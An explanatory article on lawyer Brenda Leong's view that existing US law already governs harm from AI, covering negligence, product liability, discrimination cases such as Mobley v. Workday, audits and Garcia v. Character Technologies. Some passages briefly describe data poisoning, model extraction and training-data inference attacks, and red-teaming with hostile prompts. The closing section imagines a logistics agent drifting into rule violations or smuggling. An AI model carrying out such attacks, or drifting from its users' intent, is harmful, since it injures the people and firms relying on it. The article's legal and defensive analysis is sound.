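# Brenda Leong on legal liability for harm caused by AI systems

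## Leong's work and her claim that existing law already covers AI

Brenda Leong is an American lawyer who advises companies on the legal risks of artificial intelligence (AI). According to her firm's profile page, ZwillGen's *Brenda Leong*, she was a senior lawyer at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data privacy, where she led its work on AI and ethics and specialised in facial recognition and other biometrics. She then joined BNH.AI, later called Luminos.Law, and became its managing partner before moving to ZwillGen, where she directs the AI Division. Andrew Burt co-founded BNH.AI in 2019, and Red Clover Advisors' *AI governance at scale* describes it as the first law firm run jointly by lawyers and data scientists and focused only on AI. The founders took advantage of District of Columbia rules that let non-lawyers co-own law firms, which most American jurisdictions prohibit.

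Her clients are companies. *Brenda Leong, AIGP, CIPP/US*, her page at the International Association of Privacy Professionals, describes ZwillGen as a boutique firm that represents leading technology companies. She therefore mostly explains what a business should do before anything goes wrong, and says less about how an injured person would win a lawsuit. Her firms have also sold AI audits and governance advice, so they gain when companies believe that the law already binds them. That is a reason to check her claim against other sources, several of which support it.

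### Who can be liable, and for what

Several companies usually stand behind an AI system. The developer builds or trains it. The vendor sells or licenses it to others, and may also be the developer. The deployer uses it on its own customers, applicants, clients or staff. Two kinds of claim matter most when the system injures someone. Negligence makes a company liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Strict product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm the product causes, even if nobody was careless.

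Suppose a developer trains a model to recommend insulin doses, a vendor sells the model inside an insulin pump, and a hospital, the deployer, fits the pump to a patient who then receives an overdose. To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that a careless act or omission caused the overdose. For example, the developer might never have tested the model on people with kidney disease, or the hospital might never have taught its nurses to override it. To win a strict product liability claim, the patient would instead have to show that the pump was defective when it left the vendor's control and that the defect caused the overdose. That claim could succeed even if the vendor had tested the pump with great care. The hospital would normally face only the negligence claim, because it provides treatment and does not sell pumps.

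### The 2022 interview

Leong gave an interview to the D.C. Bar, published on 19 December as *BNH.AI Experts Seek to Demystify AI Vulnerabilities & Risks in Upcoming CLE* (Murph, 2022). The next day she and Patrick Hall, BNH.AI's principal scientist, were to teach a one-hour course, "Evaluating the Liabilities of Artificial Intelligence 2022", mainly to lawyers without technical training. She wanted them to know that AI "operates in the existing legal world". She acknowledged that the United States had no federal privacy, data protection or AI statute, and that the states' privacy laws did not all mention AI. But she said a good deal of law still applied: the rules of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies, and civil rights law.

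The FTC is the clearest example. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whatever technology a company uses. *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?* (Vogel, Chertoff et al., 2024) describes how the agency applied it to Everalbum, a photo storage company. In 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about their control over its facial recognition feature, and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the data and the models it had developed from users' images. So when Leong gave her interview, an agency had already used an old consumer protection statute to make a company destroy AI models, though no court ruled on the FTC's theory because the case settled.

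Five months later, in a set of conference slides titled *Audits of AI Systems*, Leong and Rice (2023) matched existing law to the sectors where companies use AI. Employers come under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Food and Drug Administration approves software that works as a medical device, the road safety regulator deals with automated vehicles, and the workplace safety regulator has guidelines on robots. The FTC covers sectors that have no regulator of their own.

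These entries differ greatly in legal force. A worker can sue under Title VII, but a consumer cannot sue under Section 5, which only the FTC enforces, and guidelines are less binding than statutes. A compliance lawyer would still list them together, because a client has to consider each of them. The patient with the insulin pump would get compensation under few of them and would depend on state tort law.

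### Risks particular to machine learning

Much of the interview was about security and privacy, which Leong called maturing fields with some new problems. In both, machine learning adds risks that a lawyer who knows conventional computer systems could miss. She named three kinds of attack but didn't discuss what liability might follow from each. Some claims might be possible under ordinary negligence, contract and privacy law.

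Data poisoning means feeding a system false data so that it learns or produces the wrong thing. Leong pointed out that the attacker doesn't need to hack into anything. If the dosing model in the pump keeps learning from readings that hospitals send back, someone who can submit false readings can shift its recommendations for every patient. The attacker is clearly at fault but may be impossible to find. A patient could then argue that the developer was negligent in accepting the data without screening it. That argument gets easier as the attack becomes better known, because negligence depends on whether the risk was foreseeable, and a company would have difficulty claiming it wasn't once lawyers teach classes about it.

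In model extraction, an outsider works out how a model behaves, typically by sending it many queries and studying the answers, and then looks for ways to subvert it. The developer suffers the first loss because its trade secret has leaked. Liability to other people comes later. For example, an attacker with a working copy of a bank's fraud detector can test transactions on the copy until one gets through, and the customer who loses money may ask why the bank or its vendor allowed unlimited queries. A vendor that promised to keep a client's model confidential could also face a claim for breach of contract.

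The third attack reveals whose data a developer used. Models often assign higher confidence scores to records from their training data than to new ones, so an outsider who has a person's record can sometimes tell whether it was used in training. If the model was trained on diabetic patients, knowing that a person's record was used is enough to reveal their diagnosis. Health privacy law might then apply, depending on who held the records. If the developer had told patients that nobody could identify them, the FTC might treat the statement as deceptive.

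All of these stem from what Leong described as a conflict between machine learning and data minimisation, a founding principle of privacy law. Under that principle, a service collects only the data it needs and keeps it only as long as necessary, whereas machine learning needs very large amounts of data. The more data a developer keeps, the more an attacker can expose. Still, attacks account for a small share of AI failures. In the breakdown that Leong and Rice showed, security breaches and vulnerabilities made up 4.8 percent and privacy violations 18 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for algorithmic discrimination and about 19 percent for faulty performance or physical danger.

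### The argument and its weak points

Leong has put her claim to practitioners as advice, and has not set it out as a formal argument. A reconstruction needs four premises:

1. Most liability rules concern what a company does or the harm it causes, whatever tool it uses.
2. Companies now use AI to do things that these rules govern, such as lending, hiring, advertising and treating patients.
3. The lack of a federal AI statute does not exempt them.
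4. Some person or company behind the system remains answerable for what it does.

If all four hold, a company that uses AI must meet the same legal duties as one that does not.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute. The first holds well for deception and discrimination, but less well where liability depends on a legal category that courts settled before AI existed. Strict liability applies to products, not services, and Vogel and colleagues note that some courts have declined to treat AI as a product. If a court took this view of the dosing model, existing law would still apply, but the patient would have a weaker case because they could claim only negligence, at least against a developer that supplied only software.

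Leong did not state the fourth premise in 2022, but she has since, at least for her own profession. Vogel and colleagues report that the American Bar Association took the same position in a 2023 resolution, which rejected any shift of legal responsibility from people and companies to an algorithm. Under a California bill, as analysed by a state Assembly committee, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not escape liability by pleading that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The industry groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed the bill as premature and said that it would increase liability. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill is now law and concludes that accountability in the United States generally falls on the people and entities behind an AI agent.

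The California statute can be used to argue for or against the claim that existing law already covers AI. If existing law had plainly ruled the defence out, the legislature would have had little to fix. But the statute removed only that one defence and left the rest of tort law in place. This fits a much older dispute about the internet, which IAPP's *No new acronyms required* applies to AI. Judge Frank Easterbrook warned against inventing a separate body of law for each new technology and preferred to adapt existing doctrine. The law professor Lawrence Lessig answered that targeted changes sometimes make sense, and that markets, social norms and the design of a technology also regulate behaviour. In her 2022 interview, Leong started from the same position as Easterbrook. She said that much existing law applies but did not say that it is enough, so her view is compatible with Lessig's targeted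 changes.

### Whether the law has kept pace

Leong appeared on a podcast with Kevin Werbach in June 2025. According to the episode summary in The Road to Accountable AI's *Brenda Leong* (2025), she argued that technology is changing too fast, and in too complex a way, for legal systems to keep up. That sounds like a retreat from her 2022 position, but according to the same summary she also explained how companies can build their AI governance on existing regulations, the expectations of their industry and an assessment of risk in context.

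The two positions are compatible, because a law can cover a company while leaving it unclear what the company must do and how anyone could prove that it failed. Negligence law covers the developer of the dosing model, but it does not specify how many patients with kidney disease to include in testing, or how often to retest after an update. It also does not specify how a patient could show why the model produced a particular dose, especially if the model has changed since.

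Leong's own later writing has the same structure. In *Do Androids Dream of Billable Hours?*, an article on lawyers' use of AI, Leong (2026) reports that existing rules of professional conduct "fully apply" to AI tools in every jurisdiction. She says the law is least settled on legal privilege, which protects confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice. She writes that the basic elements of privilege have not changed, but the early cases point in different directions. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal court refused to protect documents that a defendant had produced on his own with a consumer AI tool, and expressly left open how it would treat a business version that a client used at a lawyer's direction. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI-assisted analysis. Although everyone in these cases agreed on which doctrine governed,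 a careful lawyer could not have predicted the results with confidence.

An earlier article on her IAPP page, *Third-party liability and product liability for AI systems*, goes further. It dates from soon after the US government published its voluntary AI risk framework in January 2023, and it concludes that traditional American approaches to software and product liability "may still apply" but will probably be insufficient for high-risk AI in fields such as health care and housing. The article thus concedes that existing law may protect people badly even where its details are clear.

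Reconciling the two statements in this way also has a drawback, because the less settled the standard of care is, the less a company learns from hearing that the law applies to it. The podcast summary's advice to look to regulations and industry expectations is sensible, but following it doesn't guarantee that a court will find that a company took reasonable care. American courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find that a whole industry was careless.

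Miriam Vogel, who heads the AI governance nonprofit EqualAI, and her colleagues, including former Secretary of Homeland Security Michael Chertoff, reach Leong's conclusion from a wider survey. They cover contracts, intellectual property and criminal justice as well as consumer protection and civil rights, and conclude that using AI does not rule out liability and can sometimes lead to it. They are also more explicit than Leong about what a plaintiff would struggle to prove in a product case. The plaintiff must show that the defect existed before the system left the developer's control, although the system may keep changing with new data. The plaintiff must often also describe a reasonable alternative design, and the industry has not agreed on what one would look like, including how to diversify training data to avoid biased results.

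Their figures show that courts had barely tested the claim when Leong first made it. Citing Stanford's AI Index, they count one AI-related tort case in the United States in 2022 and 110 AI-related cases of other kinds. Lawyers could say with confidence that tort law applied to AI, but they had almost no decisions showing how. Vogel said in Tech Brew's *This AI safety leader says it's a mistake to think of AI* (2025) that plaintiffs had only started to bring such cases. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the common law carry weight with judges, has since begun a project on civil liability for AI. The host of a podcast published by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) introduced the project by remarking that existing doctrines "clearly weren't designed with AI in mind".

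Some writers doubt that courts should fill in the details. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that it may be too early to rely heavily on tort law while social norms around AI are still forming, and that judges without technical expertise could steer the technology in unintended ways. This is an objection to using lawsuits as the main form of regulation. Leong's claim still holds, because companies face the lawsuits either way. They also cannot easily wait for courts to settle the details, since an organisation often needs 18 months to two years to build a system for governing its AI, as Vogel told Tech Brew.

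## Discrimination law and the use of audits as evidence

Leong was most specific about existing law when discussing bias. She told Murph in the 2022 interview that human institutions and their historical records are already biased, which is why the United States has civil rights laws. She said the first task is to explain that "those laws all still apply". A company has to show that its model complies with "50 years of legal precedent" on employment, finance and housing, and she said that many people don't know how to do this or haven't realised that they must.

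She named no cases, but the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) roughly fifty years before 2022. The power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better-paid jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibited the requirements, whether or not the company meant to discriminate.

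### Disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

*Griggs* established the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice's unequal effect on a protected group can amount to discrimination without proof of intent. Intentional discrimination, such as an employer telling its software to reject women, is called disparate treatment. If the software marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and so rejects more women than men, the women would claim disparate impact. Machine learning often raises this problem because a model can learn such a pattern from past hiring without anyone intending it and without receiving an applicant's sex.

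*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article on AI hiring from the University of Miami's law review, explains what each side must show in such a case. The plaintiff must identify a specific, neutral-looking practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would have met its needs with less effect on the group. So Leong's statement that a company must show compliance is sound advice on preparation, but in court the plaintiff must produce evidence first.

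Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for that first step in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. In an invented example that is not Leong's, a screening tool advances 200 of 400 applicants from group A (50 percent) and 60 of 200 from group B (30 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold.

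The ratio shows that group B advanced at three fifths of group A's rate, but not that anyone intended this, or even that the tool treated equally qualified people differently, because the groups may have differed in a skill the job needs. The employer could still win by proving that the screening criteria were necessary.

The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size. With these 600 applicants, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a million. If the tool had advanced 20 of 40 applicants from one group and 6 of 20 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in seven. Courts therefore look at statistical significance too, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out liability when the applicant pool is very large.

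### *Mobley v. Workday*

Leong's statement concerned companies that are responsible for their own systems. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court for northern California, raises the question of whether the same law applies to a vendor. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success, and in 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. After two rounds of motions to dismiss, his remaining claims were all for disparate impact, based on race, age and disability.

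Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing supported the claim that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She accepted that Workday could be an agent, since its customers had plausibly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She contrasted Workday's tools, which allegedly took part in the decision by recommending and rejecting people, with a spreadsheet, which an employer uses to sort applicants by its own criteria without delegating anything to the software's maker.

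Vendors can use this contrast as a rough test, though many products fall in between. Software that filters out applicants without a nursing licence because the employer selected that requirement is close to a spreadsheet. A model that learns from past hires and scores every applicant is much closer to what Mobley alleged. The parties will have to show with evidence which description fits Workday's tools.

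In May 2025 the court granted preliminary certification of a collective action on the age claim. The collective covers applicants over 40 whom employers have rejected through Workday's platform since September 2020. AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* describes this step as conditional and different from certification of an ordinary class action. Preliminary certification lets the plaintiffs notify other applicants, who must opt in to join. The collective could be very large, since Workday has reportedly processed more than 1.1 billion rejections.

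Workday then disputed whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot. Judge Lin allowed the claims and, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused on 6 July 2026 to let Workday appeal immediately. The collective action depends on this point, so a later reversal would remove the largest part of the case. The age statute also gives defendants an easier defence than Title VII does, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

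On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin also let claims against Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed. Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, quotes her finding that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged misconduct from Workday's California headquarters. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on the liability of its customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the judge rejected this argument, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision to hold that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. She also held that applying California law to conduct inside California is not extraterritorial, wherever the rejected applicant lives. A vendor based in California could therefore face claims under state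 law from applicants across the country.

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes a motion to dismiss as a legal "So what?", in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every allegation were true. The July order, the latest that Law360 lists, left the case without a decision on the merits. *Mobley* supports Leong's view that the old statutes apply to AI, and extends it to at least some vendors, but it doesn't yet show that an applicant can prove such a claim.

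### The federal retreat since 2025

Leong spoke in 2022, when federal agencies still enforced disparate impact law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and the EEOC later told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

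An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A worker must still file a complaint with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court after the agency closes the file. The worker does lose a public investigator who can demand an employer's records. That loss is serious in an AI case, because a rejected applicant sees only their own result and needs data on thousands of others to calculate a selection rate.

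The other two fields Leong mentioned have different legal foundations. In housing, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so agencies cannot abolish them by changing their own rules. In lending, the doctrine has depended much more on a regulation, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed rewriting that regulation to exclude disparate impact. The fifty years of precedent Leong cited are therefore least secure in lending.

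With less federal enforcement, more depends on the states and on private lawyers, whose work varies in quality. Law360 reports that in January 2026 the judge in *Mobley* said evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and questioned whether they could handle a class action.

### Why an audit needs lawyers and data scientists

In their 2023 slides, Leong and Rice described an audit as the official tracking of adherence to a policy, regulation or law. Independent reviewers carry it out against agreed standards. Leong and Rice advised against complex measures of fairness and recommended reducing a model's output to a yes-or-no result or a single number. An auditor can then apply the ratios and significance tests that discrimination law already uses. A judge is more likely to accept these than a new metric.

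ZwillGen's *Building AI Law Amid Legal Uncertainty* (2025) summarises a 2025 podcast in which Leong argued that meaningful audits require lawyers and data scientists to work closely together. Part of the reason is a problem she had earlier described to Murph, that communication between developers and legal staff is one of the biggest challenges for attorneys. An example audit in the 2023 slides gives a more technical reason, although the slides do not present it that way. The audit tested FakeFinder, a set of models that detect deepfakes, on videos of people from different groups. In the table, each figure is one group's rate divided by the rate for White faces.

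| Group | Videos flagged as fake | Genuine videos wrongly flagged | Deepfakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 1.004 | 6.4 | 0.39 |
| Black | 0.821 | 0 | 3.5 |
| South Asian | 0.694 | 0 | 0 |

A lawyer who applied only the four-fifths guideline would misread these results. South Asian faces fail the guideline in the first column, but the other columns show that the models made no errors on them. The low ratio probably means that the sample contained proportionally fewer deepfakes of South Asian people, so there was less to flag. East Asian faces pass with a nearly perfect ratio, but the models wrongly flagged genuine videos of East Asian people more than six times as often as those of White people. A bank that used the models to verify customers by video could lock out honest East Asian customers despite that ratio. Leong and Rice concluded that an auditor needs further analysis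 to find out what drives a disparity.

A data scientist working alone might choose the simplest repair for the invented hiring tool, a lower passing score for group B, but Title VII prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex. The slides suggest instead that developers leave demographic features out of a model and compare candidate models on standard discrimination measures before choosing one. Developers need the comparison because other data can stand in for the missing features. One plaintiff in *Mobley* alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

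### What an audit can establish in a dispute

An audit can show how one version of a system treated particular groups in one set of data. In a disparate impact case, that may help a defendant dispute the plaintiff's statistics. The audit doesn't excuse a proven disparity, because the claim doesn't depend on carelessness or intent, and selection rates don't show whether the criteria are necessary for the job. An employer would need separate evidence of that.

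An audit can also help the plaintiff. If it compared two models and the employer chose the one with the larger disparity for no good reason, the report would come close to proving that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, a company's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, and its response to the results are relevant to employment discrimination claims involving automated systems. A company that tests, finds a problem and does nothing may therefore get little protection from the audit.

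Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke addressed this risk in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, an article on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They acknowledged that fear of litigation discourages companies from documenting their tests, since an opponent could use the records to prove that a company knew of a flaw. They proposed attorney-client privilege as the remedy and expected courts to protect testing that a lawyer directs for the purpose of legal advice, including tests for biased hiring, but warned that no court had ruled directly on the question.

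They recommend that separate teams handle legal testing and ordinary business testing. They base this on the litigation over the data breach at the retailer Target. The company had run one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers, and the court ruled that privilege protected the lawyers' investigation. Privilege covers the report but not the underlying facts, so opposing counsel can still question employees about what the system does. A company that discloses favourable results may also lose protection for related documents, since courts do not let a party use privilege as both "a sword and a shield".

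A similar question has since arisen in *Mobley*, where a federal judge held on 1 June 2026 that privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360. Workday therefore did not have to hand the data over. The ruling bears out the article's prediction, at least for bias tests. The plaintiffs must now build their own statistics from other records, and Workday would risk losing the privilege if it cited the protected results to prove that its tools are fair.

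### Audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harms it claims to reduce. For example, if a vendor pools results from all its customers and publishes a ratio of 0.9, an employer whose own ratio is 0.6 could cite the published figure instead of checking its own results.

New York City's Local Law 144, which Leong and Rice called the first formal AI audit law, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an outside bias audit and publish the results. Gerchick et al. (2025) studied these audits and note that advocates, journalists and even some of the auditors deny that the audits fully evaluate a hiring tool. Even a correct selection ratio does not show whether the tool is accurate, is accessible to disabled applicants, or measures anything relevant to the job.

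Leong addressed the doubts about audits in "AI Audits: Who, When, How...Or Even If?", a chapter she wrote with the philosopher Evan Selinger and Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. It appears in *Collaborative intelligence*, edited by Lane and Sethumadhavan (2024). According to a university news item that Currier reposted, the chapter offers concrete suggestions for responsible audits and considers civil liberties objections.

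Leong's 2023 slides partly address audit-washing. She calls for independence and agreed standards, and cites an FTC policy on biometric technology under which a claim of accuracy can be deceptive if the tests behind it do not replicate real-world conditions. A company that advertises a weak audit may therefore create a new legal problem for itself. But the policy covers only biometrics and depends on the FTC to enforce it. Leong also asks "Who audits the auditors?" but gives no direct answer in the slides.

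Her advice on privilege makes that question harder. Eichen and colleagues write that the safest course is to disclose nothing from testing directed by lawyers to regulators or the public. But outsiders can judge an audit only if they can see how it was done. The lawyer who directs the testing also works for the company being tested, and ZwillGen markets its model audits partly as a way to "ensure defensibility". A company could follow the two-track advice by commissioning both a public audit and a private legal test. If only the public audit looked good, the company could publish it, and because that audit was never privileged, publishing it would not clearly expose the private test.

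## Product liability and negligence for generative and agentic AI

A disparate impact claim can succeed even if the employer didn't know that its software disadvantaged anyone. A negligence claim, by contrast, depends on foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable company would have expected the general kind of harm that occurred. The company doesn't need to have predicted the exact accident. For example, a developer that markets a chatbot to teenagers may owe them a duty of care if it could expect some of them to become dependent on it, even if it couldn't know which ones.

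Leong has reportedly applied this idea to chatbots. *Teen's Death Sparks Lawsuit Over AI Chatbot Accountability*, an article from the legal staffing company Legal.io, quotes her as saying that developers "must anticipate emotional and psychological impacts of their tools" while the law catches up. The article credits "an interview with Luminos.Law", her own firm at the time, but the original interview does not appear to be public, so the quotation is too thinly sourced to support any conclusion about her views. Leong also does not appear to have published a full account of when AI counts as a product. The lawsuit she was reportedly discussing is a better guide to that question and to how the idea applies to chatbots.

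### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. For ten months he had used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She claimed that the app was defectively designed, that the companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of its dangers, and that they had deceived users into believing the characters were real people.

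In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of these claims continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), but rejected a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. As in the early *Mobley* rulings, she took the allegations as true.

The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, which would defeat the product liability claims. Courts have also long refused to treat words and ideas as products, even when families alleged that a video game had inspired a killing. Judge Conway allowed Garcia to use product liability to challenge the app's design, but not the ideas in the conversations. Garcia alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The judge drew partly on a Florida case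 in which the trial court had treated a ride-hailing app as a product. A pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver in that case alleged that the driver's app had distracted the driver.

This distinction works well for an age check, which involves no expression, but less well for the chatbot's stuttering, because the stuttering consists of words and a defendant could describe it as either design or speech.

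The companies also denied owing Sewell any duty of care. Garcia conceded that they never had custody of him, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent a suicide. But Judge Conway found a duty under a broader rule of Florida law that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control the risk. Garcia's complaint alleged in detail that the companies knew of the danger. According to the complaint, Google employees had raised concerns that people would "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. In 2021 Google had also refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same two founders, citing its safety and fairness policies.

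Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. But the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participates in building it into a product that becomes defective as a result. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing and chips. Judge Conway found these allegations sufficient. She also let Garcia claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, and the judge thought Google's internal reports on its models could plausibly show it.

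In January 2026 the parties agreed "in principle" to settle (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). No jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death, and the order is one trial judge's reading of Florida law, which other courts may follow or ignore.

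### The case for treating AI as a product

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should go further than Judge Conway later did. Her argument starts from history. Early in the twentieth century, when cars exposed the public to danger on a new scale, courts allowed people to sue manufacturers they had not bought from directly. When mass production made it hard for consumers to discover what had gone wrong in a factory, courts developed strict liability. Sharkey sees AI as the next technology in this series.

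She would drop the test of whether an item is tangible, because it produces odd results. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, but a federal appeals court rejected product claims by people who became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because it considered the book's contents pure thought and expression. Sharkey notes that someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and asks whether the system's answer was more like the chart or the book.

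Leong would instead ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm. ChatGPT runs on the same code for everyone, so it resembles an off-the-shelf product. An agent fine-tuned by a developer on one law firm's past work looks more like a service. Where the answer is unclear, she would place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could most easily have prevented the harm.

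Lawsuits by injured people can also reveal risks while a technology's dangers are still unclear, and regulators can use that information. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey compares AI with hydraulic fracturing, whose dangers were so uncertain at first that regulators could hardly have written good rules.

If courts treated AI as a product, plaintiffs would benefit less than the phrase "strict liability" suggests. Sharkey explains that most courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, a test close to negligence. A plaintiff like Garcia would still benefit, because the jury would examine the app itself and she would not have to prove who at the company was careless. She could also hold sellers and component makers liable more easily.

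### Objections based on speech, software and causation

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the chatbots produce. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She doubted that each sentence reflected a person's expressive choice. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, called her analysis "cursory" in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and warned that early rulings on new media can become defaults for decades. This objection is strongest against claims about what a chatbot said and has little force against a claim about a missing age check.

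Courts also remain divided on whether software is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, notes that they have typically viewed it as a service, and predicts that negligence claims will depend on causation. The law professor Eric Goldman was sceptical of *Garcia*, and suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope.

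Garcia would have had difficulty proving causation at trial. The judge limited the product claims to design, so she would have had to connect the death to a particular feature. An age check alone might not have helped, because the app was rated for ages 12 and over at the time and Sewell was 14. Garcia would have had a better argument that the company should have checked ages and given minors a version without romantic role play and with alerts for talk of suicide.

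In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes adapting negligence to address some of these difficulties. One change would extend the duty of care to economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Another would borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from how a product failed, without identifying the faulty part. This would help plaintiffs because often nobody can say which part of a model produced a given output.

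### Two proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle by statute whether AI systems are products by defining them as "covered products", according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary lists the claims against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would face the same liability as a developer. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* adds that individuals could sue in their own right, and that a deployer could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent.

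Foreseeability would remain central. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* explains that developers would have a duty to warn of risks they knew about or should have foreseen. They would not have to warn of obvious risks, but the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18. Two more senators joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but the bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June.

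The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, has one Republican backer. The bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the publication Transformer. That wording fits AI agents better than chatbots, since an agent can injure someone who never used it.

### What tests with single prompts miss

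*Why red teaming matters even more*, which Leong wrote for Security Magazine in April 2025, deals directly with agents and is a much firmer source for her views than the Legal.io quotation. She explains that red teams usually test a generative model by giving it hostile prompts, such as asking how to build an explosive, and checking its responses. She considers this essential but not enough for an agent that plans over many steps and uses outside tools.

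Part of the problem is that small risks add up over many decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 shipping decisions a month and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a customs rule. A test of one decision would find nothing wrong 99.9 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one violation over the month is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

The calculation assumes that each decision is independent. Leong is more concerned about decisions that build on one another, where an agent can drift from what its user wanted without any single step looking like an error. She therefore recommends longer tests that simulate extended use, run by teams that also understand user behaviour. The tests should check whether users have lost control without noticing, as well as whether the system can be broken.

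She also rejects talk of machine desires, writing that programs do not "want" power and that risk depends on whether a system has capabilities nobody has recognised, whatever its supposed "intentions". This suits tort law, because a court deciding a negligence claim would ask what the company should have known the system could do and would not need a theory of the system's mind.

### The supply-chain agent

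Leong illustrates drift with a multi-agent system that manages a manufacturer's logistics. It reads invoices, anticipates shipping rates, collects data on weather and port delays, substitutes goods and reroutes deliveries. Without limits, she writes, its search for efficiencies will almost inevitably lead to violations and strained business relationships, or even to "accidental" smuggling. The quotation marks are apt because criminal smuggling generally requires knowledge or intent, although a company can owe civil penalties for a merely careless customs declaration.

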